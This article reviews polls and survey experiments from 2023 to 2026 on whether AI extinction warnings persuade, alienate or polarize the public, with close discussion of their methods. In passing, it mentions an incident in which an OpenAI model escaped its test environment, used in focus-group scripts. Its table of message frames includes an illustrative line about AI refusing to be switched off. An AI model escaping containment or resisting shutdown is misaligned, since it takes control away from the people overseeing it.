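# Does Warning of Extinction Work? Evidence from Message Tests on AI Risk, 2023 to 2026

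## What did the 2023 warnings say, and what can a message test show?

Message testing on AI risk is the study of how people respond to different descriptions of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Campaigners, pollsters and political scientists show people a warning, or ask them about one, and record what they then believe, fear or support. The subject became contentious after 2023, when many of the best-known researchers and company leaders in AI warned that the technology could end the human race. Polls soon found that majorities agreed, but some campaigners came to think the warning was poor strategy. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death, and that a popular movement about catastrophic AI risk would be hard to build and might be counterproductive. Part of this disagreement comes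 from treating different kinds of evidence as if they measured the same thing.

### The pause letter and the CAIS statement

The Future of Life Institute is a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter for short, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree quickly. The letter is dated 22 March 2023 and was public by 29 March, when the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

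The letter presents its argument as four questions about whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilization. The word "extinction" does not appear. Signatories included Bengio, the textbook author Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The institute's list of prominent signatories included no chief executive of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

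The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. It also admits that someone maliciously added false names after the letter leaked early. Critics objected, as they have to such warnings ever since, that the letter neglected the harms AI already does. The institute replied that bias, misinformation and damage to workers were "deeply concerning" too, and that nobody had to choose between the two sets of problems.

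The second warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (the CAIS statement), came on 30 May 2023 and is one sentence long. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the leading companies signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates also signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed, and that the center had confirmed each signature by email or in person.

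The center, a San Francisco nonprofit, said it kept the statement short to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show experts who took those risks seriously how many others did. Neither aim is quite the same as persuading the public, and a public poll is a poor measure of success at informing experts. The press release went further than the statement by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War" in its headline. It also covered a broader set of risks, with the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, speaking of immediate ones such as malicious use and misinformation.

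Reactions to the two texts would therefore measure different things. The pause letter warns of several dangers and makes a specific demand, so a person could be reacting to jobs, Elon Musk or the six-month pause. The CAIS statement warns only of extinction and asks for no particular policy, but it also makes a comparison with nuclear war, which a reader may dislike in itself.

### The competing frames

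A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes, so two messages can frame the same issue differently. The sample sentences below are illustrations, not wording from any test.

| Frame | What the message puts forward | Sample message |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI could end the human race | "Advanced AI could kill every person on Earth." |
| Loss of control | AI systems may act against human wishes and resist correction, whether or not extinction comes up | "Companies are building AI that may disobey us and refuse to be switched off." |
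| Misuse | People could use AI to do great harm | "Terrorists could use AI to design a new plague." |
| National security | Rival states, chiefly China, or the protection of the country | "If China gets our best AI chips, it will use them against us." |
| Present harms: jobs | AI is already costing people work | "AI is taking the jobs that young people used to start in." |
| Present harms: children | AI is already hurting the young | "Chatbots are drawing lonely teenagers away from their families." |

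The rows overlap. A message about an AI system that escapes its makers and builds a weapon belongs in more than one, as does much real campaign material.

### Persuaded, alienated, polarized

People use these three words loosely about the 2023 warnings, but each can have a meaning that a study could confirm or refute.

A message persuades if people who see it finish higher on belief, worry or policy support than a control group, who see no message or an unrelated one. The difference between the two groups' averages is the message's effect. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021), a political scientist's review of randomized experiments on many policy issues, estimates that the typical effect of an opinion article or video advertisement is about five percentage points, with a third to a half of that remaining after ten days. An extinction message that moved people by four points would therefore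 have worked nearly as well as a typical message on other issues.

A message alienates people if those who see it end up less supportive of its position than the control group, which is known as backfire, or if they come to trust the speaker less. Either can happen without the other. Coppock argues that earlier scholars often mistook dislike of a message for resistance to it, when people shift towards arguments they dislike about as much as towards arguments they like. None of the experiments in his book produced a backfire. They did not cover AI, so extinction warnings could still backfire, but such a result would be rare and a claim of it needs evidence from a control group. Negative reactions in a focus group are not enough, and neither is a finding that a message about jobs persuaded people more.

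A message polarizes if its effect differs by party in such a way that the gap between the parties widens. Both parties can move in the same direction while this happens. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, ran randomized tests of several opinion articles, one of them a piece by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Among participants from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats, on a seven-point scale. Republicans had started more than a point higher. The change in the gap is the difference between the two effects:

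1.13 − 0.54 = 0.59 points wider

That is more than twice its standard error of about 0.25, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Coppock is right to call the result parallel persuasion, because both groups moved towards the article's position, but it also meets the definition of polarization. In a second sample, of policy professionals, the effects were 0.52 and 0.29, and the difference between them was too small to distinguish from zero.

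Coppock sets aside group cues, which are messages that tell people which groups support which positions. News that Republicans in Congress back a bill, for example, tends to raise support among Republican voters and lower it among Democrats. A warning signed by a polarizing figure is part argument and part group cue, so it may divide people even if the same warning unsigned would not.

### What each kind of study can establish

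An agreement poll shows how many people will endorse a statement on a given day, but not whether the statement changed anyone's mind. Even disagreement is hard to interpret. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities collected explanations from 342 Americans who had rejected the statement. The most common objection was that other problems mattered more. Many of these people objected to the comparison with pandemics or nuclear war, and some also said that AI was worth worrying about. Rethink Priorities concluded that someone should test the wording experimentally.

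A before-and-after test asks people the same question before and after they receive a message. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, ran one at a Harvard talk that Soares gave on a book he had co-written about the danger of extinction. The 89 attendees who answered both times put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before the talk and 56.9% after it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose among seven broad ranges, and 61% chose the same range twice. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that, without a comparison group, they cannot separate the effect of the talk's arguments from the social pressure of having just sat through it. They also note that people who choose to attend such an event are not typical.

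Asking the same people for their views before and after a message can greatly exaggerate its effect. In *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, McDonald and Hanmer (2023) compared this method with a control-group design, using the argument that government bargaining over drug prices might limit access to new medicines. The argument reduced support for bargaining by 23 points relative to a control group, but by 51 points when the same people were asked before and after. Being asked twice seems to encourage people to change their answers, or to rate the argument instead of the policy. Participants in that study answered again immediately, while the Harvard audience waited about an hour, so the exaggeration may be smaller there.

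Some pollsters ask people directly whether a message made them more or less concerned. Graham and Coppock (*Asking About Attitude Change*, 2021) found that people often answer such questions with their current opinion instead of how it changed. Someone who has worried about AI for years may report that the message made them more worried, even if it didn't change their view.

A survey experiment with a control group deals with these problems by assigning people to messages at random. The groups are then alike on average in everything but the message, so a difference in their answers is an effect of the message. Of the five designs, only this one can establish persuasion, backfire or polarization as defined above. Its limits are that participants read closely because they are paid to, they usually see a message only once, and most researchers measure the result within minutes.

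Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 Americans using MaxDiff, a type of forced ranking. They wrote 18 messages on six themes (children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction). Each participant saw four messages at a time, fifteen times, and picked the most and the least compelling. Forced choices separate messages that would all score well if people rated them one at a time. But the scores are relative, so they don't show which messages, if any, would beat a control group. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from their ranking that existential risk "is not an effective theme", but a ranking alone can't show that. They do call for controlled studies of the psychological mechanisms they propose.

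Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which participants turned a dial to show their approval as they listened to a script. The argument that AI makes people dumber did poorly because users did not think it was making *them* dumber, a reason that poll percentages would not have revealed. Between two rounds, the firm replaced warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei with the story of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, and it credited the story with a sizable persuasive effect. But in the second script the firm also added an admission that the danger resembled science fiction and replaced the argument about dumbness. Because the groups were small and several things changed at once, the story's effect is a good hypothesis to test in an experiment.

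### The ladder of outcomes

Researchers also differ in what they measure. The possible outcomes, roughly from least to most demanding, are belief that a danger is real, worry about it, salience, support for a policy, action such as signing a petition or calling a representative, and voting. Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to others, and it can stay low while worry is high. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say that losing control of AI concerns them, yet people rank AI near the bottom when they compare it with war, climate change or unemployment.

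A gain on one rung does not necessarily produce a gain on the next one up. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, changed people's minds on one issue and checked whether their opinions on related issues changed too. Often they did not, even among people whose opinions normally go together. Each rung therefore has to be measured separately. The table below uses invented figures and assumes groups so large that chance does not affect the results.

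| Outcome (% of each group) | Control group | Extinction message | Jobs message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe AI could cause human extinction | 30 | 41 | 30 |
| Are worried about AI | 55 | 59 | 63 |
| Rank AI among the top three issues | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Support mandatory safety tests | 74 | 79 | 76 |
| Sign a petition on AI | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Choose the candidate who favours AI regulation | 50 | 50 | 51 |

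A campaigner could truthfully call either message the more effective one, depending on the outcome chosen. The extinction message did most to increase belief and support for safety tests, while the jobs message did most to increase worry, salience and petition signing. Neither backfired on any outcome, and neither had much effect on votes.

For the policy row, even a strong argument has little room to show an effect when nearly everyone already supports the measure. In McDonald and Hanmer's drug-price study, support for bargaining began at about 95%, and an argument in its favour barely changed it. Many proposals to regulate AI are also popular before anyone hears a message.

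### Why no experiment can measure a year of headlines

The dispute over 2023 is about months of front pages, interviews and political speeches. An experimenter can assign people to read a paragraph but cannot assign half a country to live through 2023 without the warnings, so the comparison that would settle the dispute does not exist.

A survey experiment run today measures only the effect of one more warning on people who have already seen many, including those in the control group. If an extinction message now changes no one's mind, the original coverage may have persuaded no one, or it may have already persuaded everyone open to persuasion, and the experiment can't show which. Researchers also can't estimate the effect of the coverage by scaling up from a single exposure. Coppock and colleagues found that the effect of reading one opinion article lasted at least a month, but the effects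 of a hundred articles might add up, or readers might get bored. News coverage also leads critics to respond and politicians to take sides, and a plain warning can become a party cue. A well-run experiment deliberately excludes these reactions.

Repeated polls cover the whole period, but they cannot isolate a cause. YouGov (2023) had asked Britons since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share who picked robots or AI rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% about fifteen months later. No other cause on the list rose, so general pessimism does not explain the increase well. But ChatGPT, the pause letter and the CAIS statement all appeared between those two polls, and the figures cannot show how much each contributed to the ten-point rise.

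Those who think the warnings failed face the same difficulty. Trippenbach and colleagues rightly point out that extinction risk was prominent for three years without producing a mass movement, and that few people searched the web for "AI extinction" even after the CAIS statement. But nobody knows how many would have searched, or how worried people would have been, if the signatories had said nothing.

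## How did the public respond when asked about extinction directly?

YouGov ran the largest American poll on the question, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), on 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter became public. Of the 20,810 adults asked about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. 40% were not very or not at all concerned, and 13% were not sure.

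One weakness of the poll was that, just before the extinction question, participants had read questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about the pause letter, including its fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". After some public feedback, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It asked about extinction before mentioning the pause, let people say that extinction from AI was impossible, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes. The result hardly changed, with 18% very concerned, 28% somewhat concerned, and 10% saying it was impossible. When YouGov put the original question to 1,989 adults that November, 18% were very concerned and 25% were somewhat concerned.

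Question order therefore does not explain the finding that nearly half of Americans were concerned, but it is harder to tell what their concern meant. AI came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of the sample was at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, which suggests that this type of question produces a fair amount of concern about almost any cause. Before naming any causes, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and only 43% were concerned. It is inconsistent to worry more about nuclear weapons ending humanity than about humanity ending at all, and YouGov concluded that naming a cause makes people more likely to report concern.

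The pause letter cannot explain these levels either. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls kept by the research group AI Impacts, includes a Monmouth University telephone poll from January 2023, two months before the letter. In that poll, 55% of the 805 participants were already worried about AI as an existential threat.

### Supporting regulation without worrying

Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and statistically adjusted the answers to match the national population. It estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause on some AI research, 25% opposed one, and 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Yet 72% worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves or society.

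These figures look contradictory, but they must overlap. If 70% want a regulator and 72% worry little, then the share who do both is at least

70 + 72 − 100 = 42%

Many people therefore held both views, which are compatible. Most people want someone to check that medicines are safe, but few worry about it day to day.

The ambiguity of the word "concerned" explains some of the gap between this poll and YouGov's. Rethink Priorities pointed out that it can mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that the thought of it makes the person anxious. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably say they are very concerned, support a pause, and go for weeks without thinking about it. The daily-worry question comes much closer to measuring anxiety. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose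 AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. Nuclear war still led a similar list in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), at 55%.

People also had reasons other than extinction for wanting AI controlled. In Rethink Priorities' data, expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly associated with daily worry than expecting extinction was. People who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more likely to support a pause, but the link between that belief and support for regulation was too unstable to rely on. In YouGov's second April poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those aged 65 and over. In June, YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) found that 47% of under-30s and 61% of over-65s supported a six-month pause. The oldest group was the least afraid of extinction but the most supportive of a pause, so fear of extinction can't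 be the main reason for the pause's popularity.

### How much did the wording of the pause question matter?

In the first YouGov poll, 69% supported a pause, but the question cited more than 1,000 technology leaders who wanted one and no opponents. In the second poll, YouGov randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the question.

| Version of the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
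| Six-month pause, no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| With the technology leaders' letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| With the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |

(AI Impacts lists the first figure as 58%.) YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for these versions. This was a real experiment, but a small one. With about 333 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is roughly

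1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 333) ≈ 0.07

or seven percentage points. The test could rule out a large effect of wording but not one of four or five points, which is about the size of a typical persuasive effect. All three groups had also just answered questions about AI ending the human race, so even those who saw no arguments had a reason for caution fresh in their minds. And since none of the three versions mentioned extinction, the test does not show whether an extinction frame raises support for a pause.

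The gap between YouGov's two polls is larger than any gap between the versions. Support for a pause was 69% on 3 April and 61% about a week later, when YouGov asked an identically worded question. By then the letter was older news, and the preceding questions were different. Rethink Priorities' 51% came from a question that cited only "some" technology leaders and gave the view of others who disagreed. It also had a neutral option, which 20% chose. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more in every case, but the level of support ranged from 51% to 69%.

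### The CAIS statement in three polls

Within a week of the CAIS statement's release, two organisations had tested it on the public. Rethink Priorities found on 2–3 June that 59% of adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed, while in YouGov's June poll 55% agreed and 18% disagreed. In July the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new group that campaigns for caution on AI, reported that 70% agreed.

AIPI's poll used the CAIS sentence word for word, as AI Impacts' list shows. The item looks like a different question in AIPI's press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, because the release paraphrases it.

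| Poll (2023) | Sample | Agree | Disagree | Neither or not sure | Agree, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 1–5 June | 2,000 adult citizens | 55% | 18% | 27% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June | 2,407 adults | 59% | 26% | 15% | 69% |
| AIPI, 18–21 July | 1,001 voters | 70% | 11% | 19% | 86% |

The most likely explanation for AIPI's higher figure is the rest of its questionnaire. YouGov's June poll dealt largely with jobs, schools and AI-generated images, while AIPI's contained a long series of items about catastrophe, fear and slowing AI down. Voters who answered some of those first would have been thinking about danger. The last column shows that a smaller share of undecided respondents does not fully explain the gap, and YouGov conducted both polls, so the fieldwork does not explain it either. AIPI interviewed only voters, but 61% of Biden voters and 56%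 of Trump voters agreed with the statement in YouGov's June poll, so leaving out non-voters would have added to its 55% only three or four of the fifteen points separating the polls. Opinion could also have shifted in the intervening weeks, though no other poll shows a jump of that size.

Answer options can matter more than context. AIPI announced that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. However, the item on AI Impacts' list is about concern, with 24% extremely concerned about such a threat, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned. These add up to 76%, so AIPI appears to have reported concern as belief. Three of the four answers on AIPI's scale expressed concern, compared with two of the four on YouGov's, which together drew 46%. If only the "extremely" and "very" answers count, AIPI's figure falls to 43%.

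### Why some people disagreed

To study people who rejected the CAIS statement, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 342 (31%) disagreed with the statement. One researcher sorted each of their written explanations into one or more themes, and another checked the sorting.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate share of all 1,101 |
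|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | 7% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 9% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 9% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% | 2% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% | 1% |

Many people who named other priorities wrote about climate change, which the CAIS statement does not mention. One wrote that environmental change would make humans extinct "way way sooner" than AI could begin to try. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar objection from a March 2023 poll of Americans for the research firm Public First. Among participants who put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, the most common reason, given by 53%, was that something else was more likely to destroy civilization.

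The study could not have detected a backfire or a loss of trust, because it had no control group and did not measure trust. People's answers read more like a different ranking of dangers than like alienation. About ten people dismissed the idea as science fiction, the reaction that critics of extinction warnings might fear most. More people denied that AI would cause extinction, but some of them added that AI needed careful handling anyway. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know the real reasons for their views and may make up plausible ones afterwards, so the table is better evidence of which objections come easily to mind than of what would change anyone's opinion.

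The age pattern also points towards ranking as a reason for disagreement. Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half said other priorities mattered more, against 28% of the older half. (The median age was 30, so the older half includes people in their thirties.) Rethink Priorities found this difference in an exploratory analysis and wants to see it confirmed in a larger sample, but it fits well with other polls. In YouGov's June poll, 49% of under-30s agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 58% of over-65s. Yet in April, under-30s had been twice as likely to say they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Young people seem to have been more ready than older people to believe in the danger but less ready to make it a top priority, perhaps because they were also more afraid of several other things.

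Rethink Priorities was cautious about what this implies for the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Some readers may take "alongside" to mean that AI is equally dangerous, others that it belongs in the same broad class, and others only that governments should give it some attention. Readers who think it means "equally dangerous" have the most reason to object. The comparison might provoke a backlash, but it also makes clear that the warning is about much more than lost jobs. The study could not show which effect was larger.

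### Agreement bias and weak opinions

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it claims. The CAIS statement is prone to it because it sounds responsible and objecting takes some effort. Rethink Priorities partly checked for this by also asking whether people supported or opposed the statement, and got nearly the same result, with 58% in support and 22% opposed. But an agreeable person would probably say "support" as readily as "agree". None of the three polls used the better check, which is to show a random half of the sample the opposite claim, that extinction from AI should *not* be a global priority, and count how many agree.

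There are signs that the bias toward agreeing could be large. AI Impacts lists a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which 50% agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, people had to choose from a list, without the option of simply agreeing, and 4% chose AI. The polls were six years apart and worded differently, but AI was hardly a less prominent worry in 2023.

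Low disagreement also does not necessarily mean high agreement. The *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, commissioned by a British government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, in October 2023, included a nearly identical sentence. No more than 13% disagreed in any of the nine countries polled, but agreement ranged from 56% in South Korea to 40% in Germany, where nearly half the sample must have taken neither side.

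Estimates of the probability of extinction seem even less reliable. Dupont and colleagues offered six answers for the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. Rethink Priorities let people enter any percentage for extinction by 2100, and the median was 15%. The mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say zero. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argues that true attitudes, "insofar as they exist", must be well below 15%, because people see several other risks as bigger. The argument works if people's probabilities are consistent with one another, since five separate dangers at 15% or more would leave humanity with poor odds of survival. But YouGov's participants were more concerned about particular causes of extinction than about extinction itself,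 so there is little reason to expect people's probabilities to be consistent. It seems safer to treat both medians as products of how the questions were asked than to correct one of them.

Rethink Priorities itself worried that such questions might be collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot when asked. Politicians could still learn from the polls that voters were unlikely to object to regulating AI. But AI Impacts noted that fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem, so politicians had little reason to fear losing votes by doing nothing.

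## Does reading or hearing an extinction warning change minds?

If many people make up their opinions about extinction on the spot, a warning might change those opinions easily. Johanna Roniger tested this in a survey experiment for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI, or to a control group that read none.

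All three articles said that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused them or they got out of control. The fear article covered only these dangers. The hope article emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. Comparing the articles with each other also gives a rough idea of the effect of tone.

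### What the fearful and hopeful articles changed

The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Participants rated the existential risk from AI on a seven-point scale, and the share choosing "extremely high" was 2% in the control group and 9% among those who read the fear article. With about 300 people in each group, that is

0.02 × 300 = 6 people, against 0.09 × 300 = 27 people

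The article therefore moved about 21 in 300 people to the top of the scale. The margin of error on that seven-percentage-point difference is just under four points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But 91% of those who read the most frightening version still chose a rating below the top.

The fear article also cut the share of people who rated the danger "extremely low" to a third of its level in the control group. Trippenbach and colleagues argued against extinction messages using the theory that people defend themselves against reminders of death. If many readers had defended themselves by dismissing the danger, that share would have risen.

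Roniger also asked Rethink Priorities' question about a federal regulator. All three articles increased support for regulation compared with the control group. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were too small to distinguish from chance, so the study doesn't show that hope wins more support for regulation than fear does.

The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause, even though the question included a short overview of differing opinions on the pause. Readers of the fear and hope articles were also more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. These last effects were small, and Roniger measured only intentions.

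### Fear, credibility and belief in a solution

Roniger asked participants what they had felt while reading, how credible they found the article and how effective they thought regulation would be. She then checked whether these answers could statistically account for the articles' effects.

Fear seemed to be the main reason perceived risk rose, but readers found the fear article less credible, which partly offset its effect. People who felt more fear supported regulation more. Yet support was at least as high among readers of the hope article, partly because they had more confidence that regulation would work and found the article more credible. Fear increased support for a pause, while hope reduced it. Fear and hope each made people more likely to say they would read or talk about the subject.

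This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups because Roniger could randomly assign the articles but not the feelings. Someone who already considered AI dangerous might feel more fear while reading and also rate the risk higher, even if the article changed nothing. She also used only one article for each tone, so a particular example or claim could have caused a difference that looks like an effect of emotion. Roniger wrote all three articles to keep them comparable, but she acknowledges that they differ in more than emotion. She also warns that she ran too many tests without firm hypotheses.

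Her results partly match a public health theory about fear appeals, which are messages that frighten people with a threat and usually recommend a way to avoid it. According to this theory, the extended parallel process model, people weigh the threat (how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them) and efficacy (whether the recommended response would work and whether they can carry it out). *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* explains that if both seem high, people act to reduce the danger. If the threat seems high but efficacy low, they try to reduce their fear instead, in ways such as avoiding the message, rejecting it or playing down the threat (*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, 2026). Researchers disagree about how well fear itself works, but three meta-analyses support telling people how to cope with the threat.

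Extinction from AI should be a hard case for a fear appeal, because one person can't regulate an AI company the way they can get vaccinated against a disease. The model predicts that an article offering only fear would make many people turn away. Confidence in regulation did matter in Roniger's data, as the model suggests, but the fear article increased support for a pause more than the other articles did, and its readers were more willing than the control group to learn about the subject. Perhaps the survey itself supplied the missing solution by letting people easily endorse a pause or a regulator right after reading about the danger, which people who read a frightening article at home can't do.

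Research on health messages also gives a reason to expect less from extinction warnings in practice. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024), a review of 54 articles, concludes that fear appeals affect attitudes more than intentions or behaviour. Only one of the studies it covers measured behaviour, and in that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

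Roniger noticed a similar gap between belief and policy support among Republicans in her sample, who already saw more risk from AI than other participants but were less supportive of regulating it. Their reason may be distrust of regulators, which a more frightening article would do little to reduce.

### Framing AI as progress or as Pandora's box

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) reports an experiment on a broader kind of framing than the 2023 extinction warnings. In a nationally representative American survey, people who saw AI framed as a "Pandora's box" supported it less than people who saw it framed as "social progress". The questions covered developing, funding and banning AI. The researchers also varied the accompanying picture, but it made no difference whether people saw a virtual assistant, a personal robot, a menacing AI from a film or no picture.

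Random assignment makes it likely that the text caused the difference in support. But the experiment compared two opposing frames, so it doesn't show how much the negative one lowered support and how much the positive one raised it. It also measured support for AI in general, not belief in extinction, so it is only indirect evidence about the 2023 warnings. The picture of a film villain did not change what people thought about AI in this experiment, which is of some interest to campaigners who worry about reminding people of science fiction.

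### Testing real articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, tested news items that people might see in ordinary life. It surveyed participants before and after they saw an item, without a control group. In the first round, which it dates to December 2022, it recruited 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, 50 for each of ten surveys. The items included a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning about AI and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

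In April 2023, just after the pause letter, the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans.

| Item (April 2023) | Participants with some trust in the outlet | Change in average estimated chance of extinction | Change in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on how to stop AI "going rogue" | over 80% | about +8 points | +1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must pause | over 80% | +9 points | +1.5 |
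| CNBC, Gary Marcus on the six-month pause | over 80% | +9 points | +1.3 |
| *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | over 80% | +11 points | +1.3 |
| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | over 80% | about +4 points | +1.3 |
| Fox News article on AI possibly wiping out humanity | 55% | about +4 points | +0.9 |
| Fox News video of the White House responding to concerns | 62% | about +8 points | +0.7 |

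The average increase in the estimated chance of extinction was about seven and a half points, similar to the first round. First-round participants answered before the 2023 warnings, so the similarity suggests that a few weeks of heavy coverage did not much weaken the effect of reading one more item. The comparison is loose, though, because the items and the mix of countries were different.

The Observatory concluded that reputable outlets persuade people more. The concern scores fit that conclusion, but the extinction estimates fit it less well. One *Time* article raised them by about four points, while the less trusted Fox News video raised them by about eight. The Observatory suggests that a few very high answers may have pulled up the Fox average. With only 50 people per item, a few such answers can shift the average a lot.

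The items differed in content as well as source. The Fox video showed the White House responding to other people's concerns, while the CNN and CNBC items featured academics arguing for a pause. The participants came from Prolific, whose users had favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a wide margin, according to a comment on the Observatory's results. A test on such a sample could easily underestimate how persuasive Fox News is to its usual audience.

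In the same round, the Existential Risk Observatory asked whether laboratories should pause training of systems more advanced than GPT-4. The share answering "yes" rose from 24% to 39% on average, and the share answering "yes" or "maybe" rose from 61% to 73%. The share answering "yes" to a government-imposed moratorium if the laboratories did not act rose from 22% to 35%. Final support for a laboratory pause was highest for the CNN and CNBC items, at 54%, which is unsurprising because those items argued for a pause.

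People also said they were more likely to vote in a referendum on a pause. The average increase was 1.5 points out of ten for the CNN item and for Yudkowsky's article, but only 0.1 and 0.3 for the Fox items. This question measured willingness to turn out, not support for candidates who favour regulation.

The Observatory asked the same people the same questions twice and had no control group, so its tests probably exaggerate persuasion. If the exaggeration were as large as in McDonald and Hanmer's drug-price study, the first round's 6.8-point rise would shrink to about three points, but that is only a guess.

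One of the Existential Risk Observatory's measures was especially easy to influence. Participants listed three events that might cause human extinction, saw an item about AI, and then made the list again. In the first round, an average of 40% added AI to their list or moved it up. Someone who has just watched a video about AI killing everyone will easily think of AI and can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. Only upward moves counted as an effect, so a participant who moved AI down the list was recorded as unaffected. The Observatory has also used the listing question to track how many people mention AI without prompting.

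### What happened when the argument was about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), a study by AI Impacts, reduced some of these problems by including a deliberately irrelevant argument. AI Impacts asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and asked again. Ten were real arguments for the danger, and the eleventh, shown under the same heading, was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

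In the main poll of 500 people, 65% did not change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. In numbers of people, the overall result was roughly

100 up, 75 down, 325 unchanged

If everyone who changed their estimate had moved up or down at random, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would happen about one time in fifteen, so the evidence that these short arguments persuaded anyone is weak. It looks weaker still because two of the real arguments did worse than the music argument at getting people to raise their estimates. Participants also rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a good argument from random noise.

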